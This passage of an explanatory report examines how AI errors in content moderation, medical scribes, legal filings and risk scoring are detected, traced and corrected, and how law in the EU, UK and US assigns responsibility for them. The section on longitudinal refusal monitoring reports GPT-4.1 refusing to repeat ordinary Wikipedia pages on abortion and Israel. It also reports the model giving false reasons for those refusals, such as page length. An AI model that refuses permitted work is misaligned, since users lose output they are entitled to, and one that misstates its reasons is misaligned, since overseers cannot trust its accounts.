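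In the other 7,378 cases, the platform didn't send the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%. The centre's first widely reported figure, of more than three quarters, also included default decisions, as Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains.

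People choose which decisions to contest, so even the 59% doesn't mean that platforms get most decisions wrong. A platform might remove a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly. If 3,000 of the wronged users and 2,000 of the others appeal, and the appeal body judges every case correctly, it reverses 60% of the decisions it sees, even though only 10% of the removals were wrong. If the wronged users became discouraged and only 500 of them appealed, while the other 2,000 users still did, the reversal rate would fall to 20% without any improvement in moderation.

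Organised groups also affect the figures. Three organisations that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the centre reviewed content left online, and it sided with them in 68% of those. Such groups look for posts that break the rules, so their success rate is weak evidence about the average post, but it can still help platforms decide where to look for errors. The centre agreed with digiQ, a Slovak group, in 84% of the group's reviewed disputes, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms hadn't assessed. A platform could respond by auditing a random sample of Slovak-language posts.

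A reversal on appeal doesn't show whether a language model, an older classifier or a person made the original decision. When a platform handles its own appeals, a low reversal rate may mean that the second reviewer is making the same mistakes as the first.

### Testing a model with the same questions over time

Outsiders can detect some changes without access to a company's records. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks when models refuse a request. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and used the same version of each page throughout, so that any change in the results would come from the model. Every two weeks, the system asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the pages.

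In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2%, in line with OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. Other changes came without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. The increase came from two pages, one on medical abortion and one on the history of abortion.

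Models can answer the same request differently each time, so the researchers repeated some requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, but never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular test. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased, but they could only speculate about why. The models' explanations for refusing were also unreliable. GPT-4.1 often gave a page's length as the reason, and it refused one page as too long even though it repeated longer pages more than 380 times over several rounds of testing.

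A hospital could use the same method to detect an unannounced update. If it ran 300 varied recordings that mention an allergy through the scribe every night, an update that made the scribe omit 1% of allergies would have a 95% chance of causing at least one error on the first night. Staff could then stop the scribe after about 20 faulty notes instead of 210. But if none of the 300 recordings triggered the fault, running them again would probably not help. A random audit checks new consultations every day, so the two methods work best together.

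### Finding 210 notes among 210,000

When the audit finds its first faulty note after 10.5 days, about 209 others remain undetected among the 210,000 notes written since the update. Checking them all by hand would take 15,750 hours. If staff can tell that the fault affects only consultations that mention an allergy, they need to check only 21,000 notes, which would take 1,575 hours.

Software can narrow the search further. A program that catches 90% of the faulty notes and wrongly flags 2% of the others would leave about 4,400 of the 210,000 notes for people to check, or 330 hours of work. It would also miss about 21 patients with a faulty note, so the hospital might accept more false alarms to miss fewer patients.

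Without version numbers, the hospital doesn't know when the fault began. If it went back 90 days to be safe, it would have to search 1.8 million notes. If the recordings have been deleted, staff may be unable to tell from a note alone that an allergy is missing. Hospitals have good privacy reasons to delete recordings quickly. But if they delete them after 30 days, there is a 5% chance that the audit will take longer than that and the earliest recordings will be gone before anyone starts looking.

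### Look-backs in two American law offices

Butler Snow, a large American law firm, reviewed its earlier court filings after one of its lawyers put citations invented by ChatGPT into two filings in an Alabama prison case. The firm searched 52 federal court files involving any of five lawyers since April 2023 and checked every citation in the 40 files that had any. It also hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, whose 28 lawyers independently checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. Butler Snow (2025) told the court, 12 days after a hearing on the errors, that neither firm had found another fabrication. The judge still removed three Butler Snow lawyers from the case, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

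The search was feasible because courts keep dated copies of every filing, and anyone with a legal database can check a citation. Morgan Lewis also looked for citations to real decisions that didn't support the argument. The result covers only those five lawyers' filings in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them, not the rest of the filings by a firm with more than 350 lawyers.

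The Nevada County prosecutors' review is less convincing. Their office audited 18 months of its own filings and reported no AI errors beyond the four known cases. It also found minor citation problems, which it didn't attribute to AI. It was unclear whether the office had published the audit, according to *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026). The former prosecutor responsible for three of the four cases says she can't tell which errors came from AI and which from her own drafting. Lawyers for one defendant complained that the court still didn't know which AI programs the office had used, if any. A log of drafts and versions could have answered both questions.

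Legal scholars urged the court to investigate and warned that fake citations are "the tip of the iceberg", because misstated rulings are harder to detect (*Kjoller v Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter*, 2026). In August 2026, the appeals court decided to appoint a judge to look into the errors.

### A risk score that was wrong for seven years

The Dutch probation service had a comparable problem with OxRec, a non-generative statistical tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend. Staff use its output in advice to prosecutors and judges, and the service used the tool about 44,000 times a year. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), reports that the software had mixed up the formulas for prisoners and for other people since 2018. Nobody noticed the error for years, which the inspectorate blamed on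 poor monitoring.

The inspectorate estimated that correct software would have put about 21% of people in a different risk category for general reoffending, and about 6% for violent reoffending. At 44,000 uses a year, 21% is more than 9,000 assessments a year. The service corrected the formulas in autumn 2025 and, after some preparation, stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. Until OxRec returns, staff can check each other's advice instead.

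The responsible minister told parliament that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because the probation officers' judgment can't be reconstructed (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026)). That may be true of past advice, but if the probation service kept the data behind each score, it could recalculate the scores and have an officer reassess anyone whose category changes and who is still in prison or under supervision.

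### Correcting records, judgments and accounts

Once a hospital has found the faulty notes, it should add a correction to each and keep the original text visible, because a later doctor may need to know why a colleague chose a treatment. It also has to send the correction to everyone who received a copy, including specialists and pharmacies. It should tell the patient too, since she may know of a copy the hospital has missed or may have taken a drug because of the error.

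Courts have a stronger reason to leave old decisions alone. People rely on judgments when they sell a house or remarry, so the law limits when a court can reopen one. In American federal civil cases, a party generally has one year to ask a court to reopen a judgment because of a mistake, new evidence or an opponent's fraud. If a look-back finds an invented precedent after two years, the judgment that relied on it may remain binding. The harmed party also has to learn of the error before asking. The former Nevada County prosecutor says in a sworn statement that her supervisor wouldn't let her report her mistakes immediately. Errors are even harder to trace when a court changes the official record, as the Mississippi court did when it removed its faulty order and backdated the replacement.

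Platforms can reverse a decision more easily, but restoring a post isn't enough if its removal added a strike that later helped to close the account. In one Romanian case, Appeals Centre Europe recommended that TikTok restore a post and remove the strike, and TikTok did both. The nearly 50 million reversals in the EU followed appeals by users, and reversing one decision doesn't automatically correct the same mistake elsewhere. A platform that discovers a fault in its classifier could run the corrected version on everything the faulty one removed, then restore posts whose users never appealed.

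Many moderation errors can't be corrected because the content needed to review them is missing. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, or sent only the text of the user's profile. The centre's decisions aren't binding, and platforms rarely confirm that they have carried them out. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues call for internal documentation standards and for platforms to publish their AI errors and reversal rates.

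## What the law requires and who checks

An AI scribe's stated purpose largely determines whether its maker has to test it, watch for faults and report injuries. If that purpose is medical, the scribe is a medical device, and a regulator can take it off the market. Device law doesn't apply to a scribe whose stated purpose is paperwork, even if it runs on the same model and leaves the same allergies out of patients' notes. The EU's rules on AI in courts also depend on purpose, while its platform law depends on what a service does and how many people use it.

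### Scribes in Britain

The regulator, the MHRA, set out its position for Great Britain on 29 July in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which gives nine examples. Five are not medical devices. They transcribe a consultation, summarise it, fill in problem and medication lists, suggest codes for conditions the speakers named, or draft letters and discharge summaries. In all five, a clinician reviews the output. A false "no known drug allergies" could therefore get from a consultation into a referral letter without a medical device being involved.

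The other four examples are devices. Two suggest diagnoses, and one orders tests and saves notes without review. The last only summarises, like the exempt product, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't exempt a product if its maker makes medical claims about it elsewhere. A hallucinated diagnosis doesn't by itself turn a summarising tool into a device, because the maker didn't intend the tool to diagnose.

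The maker of a class I device, the lowest class, can declare that its own product meets the rules. An approved body must certify devices in class IIa and above, which include software that calculates the probability of a disease to guide treatment. Device makers must report serious incidents. The MHRA can order a recall, and some breaches are crimes. For the exempt scribes, hospitals can still use the NHS safety standards and the registry in which suppliers certify themselves.

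The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products may face different rules because they are marketed differently, and that responsibility will fall on clinicians and hospital trusts (RCP). Doctors and patient advocates also complain that the decision relies on doctors to judge products they aren't trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. The MHRA's reading follows the legal definition, which covers diagnosis and treatment but not record-keeping. But the definition is a poor guide to harm, since the scribe that dropped "null" from a test result was only keeping records. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which can recommend changes but not order them, announced an investigation on 6 August, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

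### Advice tools in the United States and the EU

US law excludes software for administrative support and electronic patient records from the definition of a device, according to slides from the FDA, the US device regulator. The agency has treated some documentation software as administrative support, but its view of the full range of such tools is still unclear, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

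Software that advises professionals is exempt from device rules if it meets four conditions in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from recognised medical information, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Tools that help prepare discharge papers can qualify.

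The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the agency won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change benefits, for example, makers of software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnosis. The FDA would have regulated such software under its previous guidance, according to an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

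The fourth condition assumes that professionals can catch bad advice. The FDA accepts that automation bias worsens under time pressure, so it keeps software for urgent decisions under device rules. But wrong advice also misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who faced no emergency. The guidance recommends describing the software's data and validation, and says some developers may need usability tests. It sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch.

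Software that gives medical recommendations to patients counts as a medical device, because the exemption covers only advice to health professionals. But the FDA doesn't enforce its device rules for some low-risk products, and those rules may not cover a general chatbot if its maker doesn't offer it for medical use. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA's review process has little or no track record with such products. The agency can ask a court to seize a device that breaks the rules or to stop its sale.

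Under the European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to certify it. An AI scribe that only transcribes is probably not a device. AI systems that need outside certification as devices will also count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the duties that come with that status start only on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers set that date in July in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The amendment also moved machinery to a separate list with lighter direct duties but left medical devices where they were.

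### Approving updates in advance

A device maker normally needs new permission for a major change. In the United States, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application. The plan describes the expected changes, how the maker will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might allow a switch to a newer language model if the new model omits no allergies in 3,000 varied test cases.

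This works best when the maker controls the change. Generative devices can also change through their prompts, search methods and safety filters, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Many run on another company's model, which the device maker may know little about. In August, the FDA asked whether model developers could voluntarily send it confidential files about their models, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

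The same discussion paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The rarity of some errors gives the idea some support, because no affordable test before release can rule out a fault in one note in 100,000, but the trade is good only if someone does the monitoring. Comments closed on 19 October, and the paper changes no policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

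The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after release. In Britain, the MHRA expects makers who change a product to reassess each time whether it has become a medical device. If it hasn't, they can update it without the regulator's approval.

### The EU's postponed rules for courts

The AI Act treats some judicial tools as high-risk because of "potential biases, errors and opacity" (*Recital 61*). These are systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples from draft guidelines.

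| Tool | Position in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case to select precedents | High-risk |
| Searches decisions by keyword | Not high-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Not high-risk |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the case file | Exempt, as a check on completed work |

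The European Commission accepts that a faulty transcript may affect fundamental rights but excludes transcription from the category because the tool doesn't analyse anything. A timeline that leaves out a witness's statement could also mislead a judge. The law firm Cuatrecasas says lawyers' own tools are outside the category too, since lawyers don't act on behalf of a court. Most of the invented precedents in Charlotin's database came from lawyers and people representing themselves, so these rules would not have covered the tools they used.

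The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, state how accurate it is, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Makers of judicial tools assess their own compliance. The national data protection authority, or a body that meets similar conditions, supervises these tools and may not interfere with judges' independence, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 74.8*. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Each country decides whether its courts and other public bodies can be fined.

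None of this applies to judicial tools yet. The European Union postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before the duties apply, if its design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change.

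### Rules for judges and lawyers

Judges in England and Wales have had official guidance on AI since 2023. It holds them personally responsible for everything issued in their name and advises against using AI for legal research they can't verify. In June 2025, the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. The court listed penalties from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. In 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service cited AI-invented decisions in an extradition appeal.

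Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, allows the use of AI but warns against delegating core judicial work to it, such as deciding cases. It recommends that users verify all AI output and that each court write its own policy. Under California's stricter rules, state courts that let staff use generative AI must have a policy that requires reasonable steps to verify the output.

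When American lawyers sign a federal civil filing, they already certify that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court went further and required filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Because the rule covers filings, it applies whichever tool the lawyer used, including a free chatbot, but it doesn't cover judges' own orders. A lawyer could also confirm that a decision exists and is accurately cited when it doesn't support the argument, which was the main problem with the extra citations in Payne's case.

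Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. It wouldn't apply to invented precedents, because they aren't evidence. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and under the usual timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

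### Platforms in the EU and the United States

When a platform removes a post in the EU, the Digital Services Act requires it to tell the user why and whether automation played a part. Platforms, except small ones, must also offer a free complaints procedure. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software alone may not make them. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

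The Act also requires moderation statistics, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. The largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. The breakdown can reveal a classifier that works badly in Slovak, which Meta's worldwide precision figures can't, but it won't reveal one that works badly for a dialect.

The largest platforms must also reduce the systemic risks they identify, and they must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission supervises compliance with these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. According to the European Union, if such a platform contains an AI system, the Digital Services Act's assessments and audits are the starting point for checking that system under the AI Act.

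Enforcement has extended to the appeals process but has been slow. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram broke the law because users couldn't add explanations or evidence to an appeal. The Act's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not wrongful removals.

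American users have far fewer rights. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up. In 2024, the Supreme Court also indicated that the constitutional right to free speech protects a platform's choices about what to show in a feed. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent. The Act also protects platforms from liability when they remove a lawful image in good faith, so deleting is usually the safest choice. The harm done by images shared without consent may justify this, but the Act doesn't require platforms to measure how many lawful images they remove.

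### Correlated errors, look-backs and consumer tools

None of these device, court or platform rules requires anyone to measure whether different products fail on the same cases. Regulators assess one product or platform at a time, so two AI scribes could each pass while omitting the same allergies. The FDA's proposed files on language models could show which devices share a model, but not whether models from different companies make the same mistakes.

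Some laws require corrections once someone discovers an error. European and British data protection law requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data. A hospital that corrects a record must usually also tell everyone it shared the data with. That covers the allergy copied into a referral letter, if the hospital knows the note is wrong. Professional rules in most American states require lawyers to correct a false statement of law they made to a court. The AI Act requires the maker of a faulty high-risk system to fix or withdraw it and inform its users.

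Few of these duties clearly require anyone to search past work for errors that nobody has noticed yet. The accuracy principle in data protection law comes closest. A hospital that knows an update corrupted one note in a thousand could hardly call it reasonable to correct only the note it found. But the records needed for a search might not exist. Users of high-risk systems have to keep the logs for at least six months, whereas the fault in the Dutch risk score lasted about seven years.

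Haber argues that the AI Act neglects individual professionals who use consumer tools such as ChatGPT, and in practice he is largely right. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT at work is a "deployer" under the Act, but most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems. The main general duty was to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and the July amendments reduced it to taking measures to support their learning.

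His claim that professional liability presumes intentional misconduct is less convincing. A patient suing a doctor for malpractice normally has to prove only negligence, and courts have punished lawyers who simply failed to check their work. He is right that these rules developed for individual human mistakes, not for one fault that affects thousands of users at once.

### Who should answer for the errors

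Professional liability is practical because it applies whichever tool someone used, and a court or licensing board can identify the person who signed. The professional can also check the tool's output against the source. A doctor heard the patient mention the allergy, and a lawyer can look up the citation, while the company that trained the model may never see the conversation or the citation.

The incentive to check can still be weak. If looking up 15 citations takes 15 minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the check costs $75. The median fine in Charlotin's American entries that give a sum is $3,000, so the check saves money on average only if skipping it carries more than a 2.5% chance of a fine that size. Losing a client or a licence costs far more, which probably explains why many lawyers check anyway.

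Even a careful doctor sees too few of the injuries caused by AI errors to recognise a pattern. If reports reach the vendor, it can find the common cause and correct it in every hospital. This is the best argument for putting duties on companies, and it is strongest for errors that reviewers tend to miss.

The company that sells the scribe isn't always the one that trained the model, and the developer of a general model can't foresee every use. Asgari and colleagues found that the vendor's instructions affect how much a scribe omits. Holding the model's developer liable for the vendor's poor instructions would give the vendor less reason to improve them. The developer might also respond by blocking medical uses, including tools like the one that reduced errors in Nairobi.

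EU law is moving towards shared responsibility. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was negligent. Courts can ease this burden of proof in technically complex cases. The maker of a defective component, which could be a language model, can also be liable. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not a lost lawsuit or a closed account.

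A reasonable division of responsibility would make professionals answer for what they can check in a single document, and vendors answer for error rates, version records and warnings to hospitals. Model developers would have to tell vendors about changes and known faults. The AI Act already requires developers of general models to keep their documentation for vendors up to date. From December 2027 at the earliest, it will also require the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical help the suppliers will provide. In July, the European Union made breaches of that duty punishable by fines, but the duty won't cover an ordinary AI scribe or a lawyer's research tool.
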